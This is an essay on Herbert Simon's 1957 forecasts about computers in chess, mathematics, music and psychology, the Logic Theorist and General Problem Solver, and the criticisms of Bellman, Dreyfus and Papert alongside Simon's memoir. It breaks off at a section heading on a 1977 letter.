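# Herbert Simon's Models of My Life and his 1957 predictions about AI

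## What did Simon and Newell predict in 1957, and why were they so confident?

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He shared the 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, with his collaborator Allen Newell, and won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for research on decision-making in organisations. In November 1957 he told a meeting of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management and logistics, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He made three other forecasts in the same talk. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Long before then, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the forecasts a well-known example of overconfidence among AI researchers. *Models of My Life* (Simon, 1991) gives Simon's own account of the research behind the forecasts.

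Newell (1927–1992) studied physics at Stanford, left graduate mathematics at Princeton after a year, and went to work for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica with Air Force contracts. Simon met him there in 1952. According to Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, Newell and the RAND systems programmer J. C. (Cliff) Shaw got an early punched-card calculator to print imitation radar maps, which persuaded all three men that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. In 1955 Newell moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, while RAND kept paying his salary.

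### The address and its four predictions

Simon gave the address on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's twelfth national meeting in Pittsburgh. The journal *Operations Research* printed it under both men's names as the first paper in its January–February 1958 issue. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) explained that Simon had presented the paper and that its content was joint work. As a precedent, they cited the verse of Genesis in which the voice is Jacob's and the hands are Esau's.

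Some later recollections get the occasion wrong. In his obituary of Simon, which appears on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Hans Berliner, a chess programmer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, remembered it as Simon's 1956 inaugural address as president of the society. The journal record rules that out. Simon also gave the year as 1957 in an email to the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, who had asked him for a citation (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

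The economics blog Conversable Economist carries long extracts from the printed text. Simon said that he was willing to make four predictions, "to be realized within the next ten years":

1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
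4. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The proviso about the rules covers only a chess federation refusing to let a machine play for the title, not a machine that plays too weakly. The blog's extract of the psychology prediction stops at "qualitative statements", which would include almost any psychological theory ever written. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the whole sentence in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. The full version is a much stronger forecast, that even the theories in ordinary prose would be about programs.

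Simon followed the list with a broader statement. He said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Their abilities would grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle every kind of problem "to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for this. The ten-year limit applied only to the four predictions, so it is a mistake to say that Simon promised a machine with the full range of human abilities by 1967.

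The predictions came near the end of an argument about management. Simon told his audience that operations research had succeeded with well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly in numbers and solve by known and feasible computations. Most problems executives face are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Most practical problems have no workable algorithm. Simon reported that researchers had begun to understand how people handle such problems and to program computers to do the same.

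Simon's evidence was thin, and he warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and Simon's own group had one that found proofs in logic. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music that a competent judge had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. Three of the four predictions extended these results, from logic proofs to an important theorem, from rudimentary chess to the world title, and from an interesting counterpoint exercise to music that critics admire. Simon added an estimate of how quickly this would happen, and said he was relying on these developments and on the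 pace of the research.

### Heuristic search and the Logic Theorist

Simon had earlier expected slower progress. In chapter 13 of *Models of My Life*, he quotes a 1950 talk in which he reassured business executives that "quite a span of years if not generations" would pass before they became obsolete. At the time, he thought of computers as calculating machines. He changed his mind because of a method called heuristic search and a program that used it.

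Chess illustrates the problem the method addresses. A player in a typical position has about thirty legal moves, and the opponent has about as many replies to each. Looking four half-moves ahead means considering some 800,000 lines of play, and each further half-move multiplies that number by thirty. Human players cannot examine nearly that many, so they use rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves and settle for one that is good enough. Newell had encountered this idea at Stanford in the lectures of the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* (1945) revived the word "heuristic" for the art of discovery. A heuristic may steer the search away from the only solution, but it makes searches possible that would otherwise never finish.

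Newell began with chess. Early in 1955 he published a design for a machine that would play in this selective way, but he never built it. Simon explained why they changed plans in a letter of 3 January 1956 to Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who studied chess players. He wrote that chess relies too much on unconscious visual perception, and that perception was the hardest thing to simulate. The group tried geometry next, in October 1955, but diagrams raised the same problem. Around the start of November they turned to symbolic logic, which has no diagrams. Simon had a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter proves some sixty theorems about "or", "not" and "implies" from five axioms.

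The resulting program, the Logic Theorist, works backwards from the theorem it has to prove. It first looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that becomes the goal when other expressions replace its variables. If it finds none, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies the goal" and tries to prove A instead. For a goal of the form "a implies c", it can also take a known theorem "a implies b" and try to prove "b implies c". It repeats these steps on each new goal until one matches a known axiom or theorem, or until it reaches a preset limit of effort. It can use each theorem it proves in later proofs.

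On 15 December 1955 Simon worked through a first proof by hand, following the rules as literally as a computer would, and he always celebrated that date as the birthday of heuristic problem solving by computer. According to Edward Feigenbaum, then one of his students, Simon told his class after the holiday that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". Simon allows in the memoir that he may have said it, and adds that he should have included Shaw. No machine was involved yet. In January 1956 he gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with the instructions for one part of the program or the contents of one part of its memory. They proved the theorems he set them by calling on one another in turn. The dates for the autumn of 1955 deserve some trust because Simon took them from a memorandum he wrote in July 1957 rather than from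 thirty-year-old memories.

RAND's JOHNNIAC computer produced the first complete proof by a machine on 9 August 1956. It proved theorem 2.01 of *Principia*, which states that if p implies not-p, then not-p. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, got a 1963 version of the program running again, and his printout shows how simple the proof was. The program starts from the axiom that "A or A" implies A and substitutes not-p for A, which gives "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the program can rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

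Shrager dates the first machine proofs somewhat later, to late 1956 and early 1957, but good evidence from the time supports the August date. Simon wrote to Russell on 2 October 1956 that JOHNNIAC had produced its first proof about two months before. The entry in the catalogue of Russell's archives, BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3085* (2014), gives the same date for the letter. In the 1957 runs, the program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. Shrager's revived version proved 16 of the 23 he gave it.

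### A shorter proof of theorem 2.85

One result pleased the group more than any other. Theorem 2.85 states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p holds or q implies r. In symbols, with ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies":

((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r))

This is easy to see. If p is true, the conclusion is true. If p is false, "p or q" reduces to q and "p or r" reduces to r, so the premise and the conclusion both reduce to "q implies r". Whitehead and Russell could not argue that way, since they had to derive everything from their axioms. Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, counts six rather obscure steps and three earlier theorems in their proof.

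The Logic Theorist found a more direct route, which Simon described to Russell on 9 September 1957. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Axiom 1.3 gives q → (p ∨ q).
2. Implications chain together: if q implies one thing and that thing implies another, then q implies the other. From line 1 it follows that ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → (p ∨ r)).
3. By the definition of "implies", the right-hand side of line 2 is ¬q ∨ (p ∨ r).
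4. Axiom 1.5 allows a reordering of the terms, to p ∨ (¬q ∨ r).
5. By the same definition this is p ∨ (q → r), and the theorem follows.

(In his letter, Simon cites theorem 2.05 for line 2. Theorem 2.06, which is the same except for the order of the premises, gives the line in one step.) The machine took less than five minutes. Simon told Russell that the group was "much struck by its virtuosity".

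On 21 September 1957, less than eight weeks before the Pittsburgh banquet, Russell wrote that he was delighted by the machine's superiority to Whitehead and himself. A year earlier, in his reply to Simon's first letter, he had regretted that he and Whitehead had "wasted ten years doing it by hand" and said he was quite willing to believe that a machine could do everything in deductive logic. Encouragement from Russell is unlikely to have made Simon more cautious.

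The group sent the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* a paper on the proof, with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the editor, Stephen Kleene, rejected it. According to Simon, Kleene replied that the methods of *Principia* were out of date and that one more proof within that system was not a new result. Pratt found another version, in which the journal refused to publish a proof co-authored by a computer program, and he could not establish which was right. Simon's account is probably the better one because he was involved and names both the editor and the reason, though he published it more than thirty years later.

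Kleene's reason, if Simon reports it correctly, bears directly on the prediction about mathematics. The Logic Theorist had found a new proof of a statement that logicians had known to be true for over forty years, and that anyone can check by a mechanical procedure in a minute or two. An important new theorem is a statement that nobody has yet proved and that mathematicians care about. The group had never aimed at efficient theorem proving. When the logician Hao Wang and others wrote much faster programs and called the Logic Theorist primitive, Simon replied that they had misunderstood its purpose, which was cognitive simulation, or writing programs that solve problems the way people do, as theories of human thinking. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't support the forecast, because a program designed to prove elementary theorems the way people do is weak evidence that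 another will soon prove important ones.

### The General Problem Solver, and the missing chess program

By the autumn of 1957 the group also had a more ambitious design. They had begun to tape-record volunteers who talked aloud while solving logic puzzles, to find out whether the Logic Theorist worked the way people do. After the first transcripts, in the spring of 1957, it did not seem to; Simon writes in chapter 14 that the program "did not fit at all well the detail of human behavior". That summer he and Newell noticed in one transcript that the volunteer was using a different method, which they named means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, recalls an action that tends to reduce differences of that kind, carries it out, then compares again. For example, someone five miles from where they want to be thinks of a bicycle or a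 car.

Because nothing in this procedure depends on the subject matter, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program they built on it the General Problem Solver. Given a description of the possible situations, the available actions and the differences each action reduces, it should in principle work on any problem. They had the general flow diagram before the end of October 1957, a couple of weeks before the address. The timing probably explains a good deal of their confidence, since researchers who have just drawn up a method that seems to apply to everything have some reason to expect quick results in fields they have hardly touched. But the General Problem Solver was still a diagram, and in the spring of 1958 the group had simulated it by hand but not yet run it on a computer.

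The group had better grounds for the psychology prediction than for the others, at least as a statement of its own plans. By mid-1957 it had already written a paper for psychologists that presented a theory of problem solving as a program. It was less certain that "most" psychologists would follow.

The chess prediction had the least support. When Simon forecast a world champion, his group had no working chess program. They had Newell's unbuilt design and a general method that had so far been shown to work only on elementary logic. Simon writes in chapter 14 that work on a chess program had been "nearly dormant since 1955" and resumed only toward the end of 1957. The NSS chess program, named after Newell, Shaw and Simon, was running by the spring of 1958, and Simon admits that it played poor chess. Berliner must have been wrong about the order of events, because he believed that the prediction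 rested on this program. He remembered laughing because he had read about the program and knew how far it was from master play.

### Bellman's letter and the reply

The first printed objection came from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND who had invented dynamic programming, a technique for solving a large problem by solving a series of smaller ones. *Operations Research* received his letter on 20 March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, and printed it later that year. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) offered a rule for those who want to be prophets with honour in their own time and country. His "Principle of Optimism" was "Never make negative predictions." The joke has a point, because people enjoy hearing what machines will soon do, and a forecaster can get credit years before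 anyone can check the prediction.

Bellman's more serious complaint was about what Simon and Newell claimed machines could already do. He thought it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean when applied to machines. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he also accused Simon of mysticism. His objection to the wording was sound. In the address, Simon and Newell described programs that sorted two letters of the alphabet or proved textbook logic, then claimed that machines think, without offering a test for whether a machine was thinking.

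The journal printed Simon and Newell's answer, *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), directly after Bellman's letter. Simon and Newell summarized his case as three charges, that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered them in turn. They used "think" and "learn" in the ordinary sense rather than a special technical one, and wrote that they had given no definitions because they meant by the words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

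## How did Hubert Dreyfus use the failed predictions against Simon?

Bellman had objected to the wording of the address, but Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) criticized the forecasts themselves and treated them as evidence about what computers can ever do. Dreyfus was a philosopher then teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his field was phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess Newell and Simon's research. He gave a talk at RAND in August 1964, and RAND issued the written version in December 1965 with a note that the views were the author's own.

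### The predictions in Dreyfus's texts

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began his case with Simon's talk, quoting the statement about machines that think, learn and create and then listing all four predictions. The ten-year deadline was still two years away, so he wrote that it was too early for a definitive test. He hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to measure their vision against reality.

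The *New Yorker* brought the paper to a much larger audience in June 1966. In the extract from its article in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years …*, Jacob Brackman repeats the four predictions and recommends "a lovely paper" which, in his summary, says that computers "can't, and won't".

The deadline had passed by the time Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in which he complained that the tenth anniversary of the talk had gone unnoticed. (He revised the book in 1979, and MIT Press reissued it in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.) The 1972 edition lists only three predictions, introduced with the words "among other things", and leaves out the one about music. Dreyfus also cuts music, without marking the omission, from a 1958 passage by Newell, Shaw and Simon that he had quoted more fully in 1965.

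He bases his verdict of failure on two of the three that remain, chess and mathematics. On chess, he reports that the computer was "at best a class C amateur". On mathematics, he plays down a supposedly new proof in geometry. He also mentions a program called SAM that had solved an open problem in lattice theory, but a mathematician had guided it, and he counts this as a success for cooperation between people and machines. In an endnote, he concedes that the psychology prediction had "been partially fulfilled" but doubts that the change was an improvement.

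### From a missed deadline to a limit in principle

Dreyfus did not number the steps of his argument, but across the two texts it runs roughly like this:

1. Simon's predictions failed, or by 1965 were clearly going to.
2. In every branch of AI, programs did well on simple tasks at first and then stalled on harder ones.
3. People manage the harder tasks through abilities that do not consist in following rules.
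4. A digital computer can only apply rules to separate items of data.
5. The failure is therefore one of principle, and more time will not cure it.

Dreyfus had considerable evidence for step 2. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but after nine years of work on chess, machines still played badly, though they had moved from a six-by-six board to a full one. The General Problem Solver could solve the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river, but in 1967 Newell and a colleague announced that they were retiring its code. Government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation by the time a 1966 report found no predictable prospect of a useful system. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a geometry program, had forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and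 Dreyfus counted that as another missed deadline.

For step 3, Dreyfus relied mostly on chess. Newell and Simon had published a transcript of a player thinking aloud, who first notices that an opposing rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player can't have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus also doubted that the player had counted unconsciously, since he would then have had no obvious reason to switch to slow, conscious counting just as he reached the interesting part. He thought the rest of the board stays on the fringes of the player's consciousness and makes some areas look promising or dangerous, though the player never considers it piece by piece.

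He described two more such abilities: distinguishing what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. In 1972 he traced them to people having bodies and needs and always being in some situation. He called this way of being "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques", an odd phrase because the last four words greatly weaken "in principle". In both texts he limited the claim to digital computers.

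A missed deadline establishes step 1 and lends some support to step 2, because something must have been harder than Simon thought. It has no bearing on steps 3 and 4, which depend on the chess transcript and on philosophy. It doesn't establish step 5 either, because after ten years a task that will take forty looks the same as an impossible one. Dreyfus asked whether researchers were on a continuum where each advance takes more effort than the last, or were like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. He chose the second view and concluded that "the boundary is near", although the results up to 1965 fit either one.

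Seymour Papert, a mathematician and a leader of AI research at MIT, attacked this inference in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long memo he marked as a draft, not for distribution. He listed four kinds of barrier that can stop a project: things no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. Dreyfus had taken the stalled projects as signs of the first kind. Most of them were small experiments on small machines, and Papert thought they had taken far less programming than an ordinary time-sharing system.

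Papert also complained that Dreyfus never considered quantities. Dreyfus had classed checkers with the games computers can master and chess with those they can't, partly because a checkers program could explore "all possibilities" as many as twenty moves deep. A checkers position offers about seven legal moves, so there are 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences of twenty moves. A machine that examined a million sequences a second would need some 2,500 years to get through them, and no checkers program was doing that. The number of possibilities grows faster in chess, but the difference is one of degree, and how much it matters depends on the computer.

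The argument has another gap between steps 3 and 5. Even if people play chess by zeroing in, a machine might play well in some other way, as Dreyfus's own examples suggest. He pointed out that Wang's logic program, which used no heuristics, had proved every theorem in the set, including those the Logic Theorist had failed to prove. He added that wherever anyone had made the comparison, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition and chess, programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them. This was a serious criticism of cognitive simulation, and so of Simon's reasons for confidence, but it also weakens the idea that a chess machine needs anything like the fringes of consciousness.

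### The game against Mac Hack

Work on the program that became known as Mac Hack began at MIT in mid-November 1966, almost a year after the RAND paper (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, *The Greenblatt Chess Program*, 1967). Richard Greenblatt, its main programmer, describes its search method in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005). A routine picked out the most plausible legal moves. In tournaments the program then examined the best fifteen at each of the first two half-moves, nine at each of the next two and seven at the fifth, and followed exchanges of pieces further. Captures aside, it examined at most about 128,000 lines of play, compared with 24 million for a program that looks at thirty moves at each of the five half-moves. This was heuristic search of the general kind Simon had recommended. Papert loosely compared the move-picking routine to Dreyfus's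 zeroing in.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play the program, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with one comment, taken from the RAND paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus replied that the newsletter had misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. He repeated the point in *What Computers Can't Do* because Alvin Toffler had written in *Future Shock* that Dreyfus thought no computer would ever play amateur chess.

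He was right about the sentence, which begins with "Still", comes at the end of a survey of existing programs, and ends with a remark that the world championship was only two years away. It also described the field fairly at the time. Kuck (1968), reviewing Greenblatt's paper in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called Greenblatt's program the first to play a creditable amateur tournament game.

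Dreyfus wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the NSS chess program in 35 moves in October 1960. Later retellings have exaggerated this claim. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, and the anthropology blog CASTAC gives a similar version.

Papert rejected the defence because Dreyfus had used the sentence as evidence of stagnation. In the summary of the same paper, Dreyfus had also predicted that significant developments in two areas of intelligent activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and he placed chess in one of them. Papert asked whether Mac Hack was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus had been wrong within two years. If it wasn't, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would play better than ordinary people, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluding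 themselves. The second case does little for Simon, who had forecast a world champion.

The game is a nearly worthless measure of the program's strength. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as a beginner. Tournament results are a better guide. Chess for All Ages (2017) found provisional American ratings for the program of 1338 in June 1967 and 1493 later that year, on a scale where masters start at 2200. Greenblatt remembered its best performance in a single tournament as about 1820. Class C runs from 1400 to 1599, so Dreyfus's description in 1972 was a little ungenerous but close. When Simon's ten years ran out, the best-known chess program could beat Dreyfus but would have had no chance against a master.

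### The charge that Simon hid the difficulties

Dreyfus also accused Simon of a lack of candour, which is a separate issue from the limits of computers. According to Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon in 1958 announced a chess program that they had not finished debugging, said nothing while it lost its "five or six poor games", and let others believe that machines already played well. In October 1962, Simon and Peter Simon published an article in *Behavioral Science* about "highly creative" chess combinations. Dreyfus thought the article misleadingly implied that similar methods would explain master play in general, and that it gave the impression "that the chess prediction is almost realized".

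Papert answered in a chapter headed "Liars?". He pointed out that the Simons' 1962 article was about a set of rules that people could follow by hand to find checkmating combinations in textbook positions, not a chess-playing computer. The Simons called the rules a "program" by analogy. The rules depended on giving check, which leaves the opponent few replies. Dreyfus had complained that the article mentioned this restriction without emphasising it, but Papert counted four places where the Simons state it. He added that a frank assessment of chess programs as "mediocre" appeared only four months later, and that Dreyfus himself quotes it a few pages after accusing Simon of silence.

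Papert is right about the content of the article, and the passages Dreyfus chose for an endnote in 1972 help confirm this. In one of them, the Simons conclude that expert players find combinations because "their programs" contain powerful selective heuristics, and the programs they mean are those of human players. Yet in the main text of the book, Dreyfus wrote of a program that "played" such endings, where in 1965 he had written "will play". He reasonably complained that the Simons generalised too far from attacks in which the defender has hardly any choice, but they had stated that restriction openly in print.

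The "mediocre" verdict is weaker support for Simon than Papert supposed. Papert and Dreyfus both credit it to Newell, Shaw and Simon, but Dreyfus's bibliography lists its source, a RAND memorandum of February 1963, under Newell alone. Newell had also admitted, in a December 1962 memorandum that Dreyfus praised for "a candor rare in the field", that most of the problems of organising the group's programs remained unsolved. Simon's closest collaborator was therefore not hiding the difficulties. Still, the verdict came more than two years after the ten-year-old's victory, and Papert does not explain the delay.

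Much of Dreyfus's other evidence concerns claims for which Simon was not responsible. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying in 1959 that chess machines could match textbook moves into the middle game. Papert supplied Wiener's next sentence, which says that the machines "commit absurdities" when they go wrong. Dreyfus also mocked the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for hailing as new a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, when the proof goes back to Pappus, around AD 300. Dreyfus was right that the proof was old, but according to Papert it came from rules that researchers had worked through by hand in 1956, before any program existed, and Gelernter's papers never mention it. Dreyfus had a much better example of exaggeration in the British researcher Donald Michie, who wrote in October 1968 that machines could play chess "at championship level".

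Dreyfus's most awkward quotation for Simon comes from a RAND paper of September 1958. In it, Newell, Shaw and Simon repeat the forecasts about mathematics and music, then add that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still missing. They cite their experience with logic and chess, but their only experience with chess was a program that still had bugs.

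## What does Models of My Life say about the predictions and their critics?

Simon had a chance to answer Dreyfus in *Models of My Life*, published by Basic Books in 1991, more than twenty-three years after the ten-year deadline for his predictions. The book is 415 pages long and covers his family, travels and university politics as well as his research. He describes his life as a walk through a maze and includes a short story he wrote on that idea, about a man searching for meals in a windowless castle. Chapters 12 to 14 cover artificial intelligence, from its intellectual background to his group's research up to 1978. Chapter 17, "On Being Argumentative", is about his quarrels with other scholars.

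Simon mentions critics almost as soon as he mentions AI. Early in chapter 12, he writes that he, Newell and Shaw "solved the venerable mind/body problem" by explaining how a system made of matter can have the properties of mind. He adds that they became notorious and attracted critics "who knew in their hearts that machines could not think".

### The forecasts and the missing deadline

Simon doesn't mention the Pittsburgh address or its four predictions in chapters 12 to 14, where he tells the story of the research, or at the start of chapter 17, where he explains how he and Newell dealt with critics. In chapter 14 he quotes a talk he gave on 26 August 1957, eleven weeks before the address, as an early version of an idea that became important in psychology. He said in the talk that experienced decision makers have a stored repertoire of possible actions, while novices have to construct them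 on the spot. Someone who read only these chapters would not learn that the group had set itself a deadline.

Simon discussed the timing in a newspaper interview rather than in the memoir. On 17 March 1991, the *New York Times* printed a short telephone interview by Sarah Boxer beside *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), Sherry Turkle's review of the memoir. Simon told Boxer that he still felt good about the chess prediction and that "only the time frame was a bit short". That understated the error, since he had allowed ten years and thirty-three had gone by without a computer champion.

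In the memoir Simon is much more patient about the pace of research than in his predictions. He writes in chapter 14 that the group eventually wanted to model the whole of human cognition, "a goal that would keep us busy indefinitely". At the end of the chapter he compares the field to a plain that explorers are crossing, and says that in 1978 there were "no signs that it would all be explored soon". He does not comment on how this differs from his 1957 expectation that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future".

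Chapter 14 also contains a plausible explanation for the delay, although Simon does not offer it as one. In October 1957 the General Problem Solver had looked like a method for almost anything. The group later studied people solving puzzles such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter must be replaced with a digit to make the sum correct (9567 + 1085 = 10652). The General Problem Solver's way of choosing the next step did not predict what people did. Their transcripts looked more like the output of a production system, a set of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action", with priorities that decide which rule to use when several apply. Simon and Newell were using such systems to analyse chess and puzzle transcripts by 1965.

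Simon concluded that experts solve many problems by recognising familiar cues, with little or no search. He describes a shift in the 1960s from programs that relied on general problem-solving skill to programs that relied on large stores of specific knowledge. The confidence behind the 1957 predictions rested largely on general methods, but if expertise depends on a large store of specific knowledge, a program also needed such a store to play chess as masters do.

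He also admits that in all the early problem-solving programs, the user had to supply the internal description of the problem, so the programs skipped the work of understanding it. This is close to Dreyfus's complaint that people have to distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is accidental before they can start on it. Simon treated the gap as a research topic. He and John R. Hayes later built UNDERSTAND, a program that read a problem's instructions in ordinary language and turned them into a form that a General Problem Solver could use. Simon calls the program a partial theory of how people understand language.

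Simon's fourth prediction was that most psychological theories would be programs or statements about programs. By his own account, many psychologists adopted the vocabulary of information processing but not the programs. He writes that the information-processing label had become "positively faddish" and that "everyone is an information-processing psychologist". But he separates his own research from a more experimental variety, whose followers studied simpler tasks and were "not particularly committed, or committed at all, to computer simulation". His experiments with Bill Chase on the memory of chess players caught on much faster than his programs did. He complains that EPAM, a program that simulates rote learning, "still suffers from neglect".

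### Grandmaster programs and Dreyfus's "temporary delight"

In chapter 14, Simon mentions Dreyfus once, in a parenthesis, writing that the NSS chess program played poorly, "to the temporary delight of Hubert Dreyfus", whom he calls a well-known professional critic of AI. He is otherwise frank about the group's chess programs. MATER, which he described in 1966 with George Baylor, a graduate student, grew out of his earlier research with his son on checkmating combinations. Simon calls it formidable at finding deep combinations but "useless in other aspects of chess playing". This assessment supports Dreyfus's complaint that the Simons had generalised too far from mating attacks.

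Simon was a good enough player to judge these programs. When work on the NSS program began, he started playing regularly at the Pittsburgh Chess Club, with the research as his excuse. He reached a rating of 1853, well above Mac Hack's in 1967, and once beat the strongest player in the city. He gave up when he saw that keeping pace would take a day or two every week.

By 1991, chess programs were far stronger. They had reached grandmaster strength, the highest rank below world champion, and sometimes examined fifty million or more possibilities before a move. A human player examines perhaps a hundred in a difficult position, about half a million times fewer. In the memoir, Simon grants that these programs also used extensive chess knowledge, but writes that they "belong to A.I., not to cognitive science". Their programmers wanted to win games, and a program that examined fifty million positions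 was useless for simulating human thinking, however well it played.

Simon's chess prediction required only that a digital computer become champion, by any method, so a brute-force program would count. In 1991 it was reasonable to expect a computer champion within some years. But Simon had based his forecast on heuristic search and on programs built to resemble human thinking, and the grandmaster programs owed much of their strength to speed. He could be credited with foreseeing the result, but it was coming largely through methods he had not been recommending.

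This also affects the joke about Dreyfus. His delight was temporary only if better programs ended it, and the NSS program never improved enough to do that. Mac Hack and its successors did, but the strongest of them are the ones Simon excludes from cognitive science one paragraph earlier. These programs are good evidence against Dreyfus's claim that significant progress in chess would need a different sort of computer, but they don't show that Simon's group was right about how people play.

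### Answering critics with programs

In chapter 17 Simon writes that he and Newell had spent little time replying explicitly to behaviourist, Gestalt or phenomenological critics. (Behaviourists studied only observable behaviour, and Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive patterns as wholes.) "Let philosophers weave webs of words", he writes; "such webs break easily". He calls the policy "propaganda of the deed", a phrase he attributes to either Bakunin or Sorel, and says the best rhetoric comes from building models and running experiments.

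Simon's silence can't have come from a dislike of argument. He describes his later papers on economics as "overtly combative". In chapter 14 he reprints the psychologist George Miller's account of a quarrel over a book that Simon and Newell thought had stolen their ideas and got them wrong. Miller recalled that if you backed off from Simon, "he'll bully the hell out of you". Simon and Newell had also answered Bellman in print in 1958. Simon chose to stay silent because he thought most philosophers weren't worth the effort of arguing with.

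Simon gives three examples of the policy at work:

- In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser asserted that computers could not respond to emotions or pursue several goals at once. Simon took this seriously and in 1967 published a model of how motives and emotions control thinking.
- In 1965 two researchers, Tichomirov and Poznyanskaya, argued that a computer scanning a chessboard could not grasp the relations between pieces as wholes, the way masters do. In 1969 Simon and Michael Barenfeld published a program that simulated an expert's eye movements over an unfamiliar position.
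- Phenomenologists claimed that programs could not discover laws or invent concepts. Simon says that proving them wrong was a major motive for his research on programs that make scientific discoveries.

The chess example is the most relevant to Dreyfus, although Simon does not mention him in connection with it. Dreyfus had attributed zeroing in to a vague awareness of the whole board. Simon reports that ordinary chess heuristics were enough to reproduce the eye movements, with no special process for taking in the whole position. If so, a player's eyes can go quickly to the right area without the kind of awareness Dreyfus described. This is an answer to part of his case, but it doesn't establish that masters direct their eyes by the same rules, and a program that looks in the right places may still choose a bad move.

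The emotion example is weaker, partly because Simon himself said, when the memoir came out, that artificial intelligence "is only a model of human choice, not of human emotion". In the same interview with Boxer, printed with Turkle's review, he said that nobody had ever tried to model two people married to each other. The 1967 model may have refuted the claim that no program could handle several goals at once, but Simon evidently did not think that his field had explained emotion.

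He calls these programs "constructive proofs", and they are a sound answer to one kind of objection. If a critic says that no computer can do something, one computer that does it settles the matter better than any debate could. But nothing that Simon built in 1969, or that anyone built by 1991, could change the fact that no computer was world champion in 1967. Later programs could at most show that the forecast was wrong about the date and right about the possibility, which is how he put it to Boxer. The policy also doesn't answer Bellman's complaint about undefined words, since a program can't define them after the fact.

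Simon had another reason for his silence. He thought that anyone who argues that machines think starts at a disadvantage, because most people already believe that they can't. To them, a short argument seems conclusive: computers are machines, machines cannot think, so computers cannot think. The reply that human beings are machines too persuades only those who already accept it. Simon compares his position to Darwin's on the descent of man and Galileo's on the motion of the Earth, and expects working programs to convince "all but the most hardened fundamentalists" in time. This fairly describes much popular resistance to AI, but Dreyfus had argued largely from chess transcripts and stalled projects, not from a general belief that machines can't think.

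### The letter of 21 May 1977

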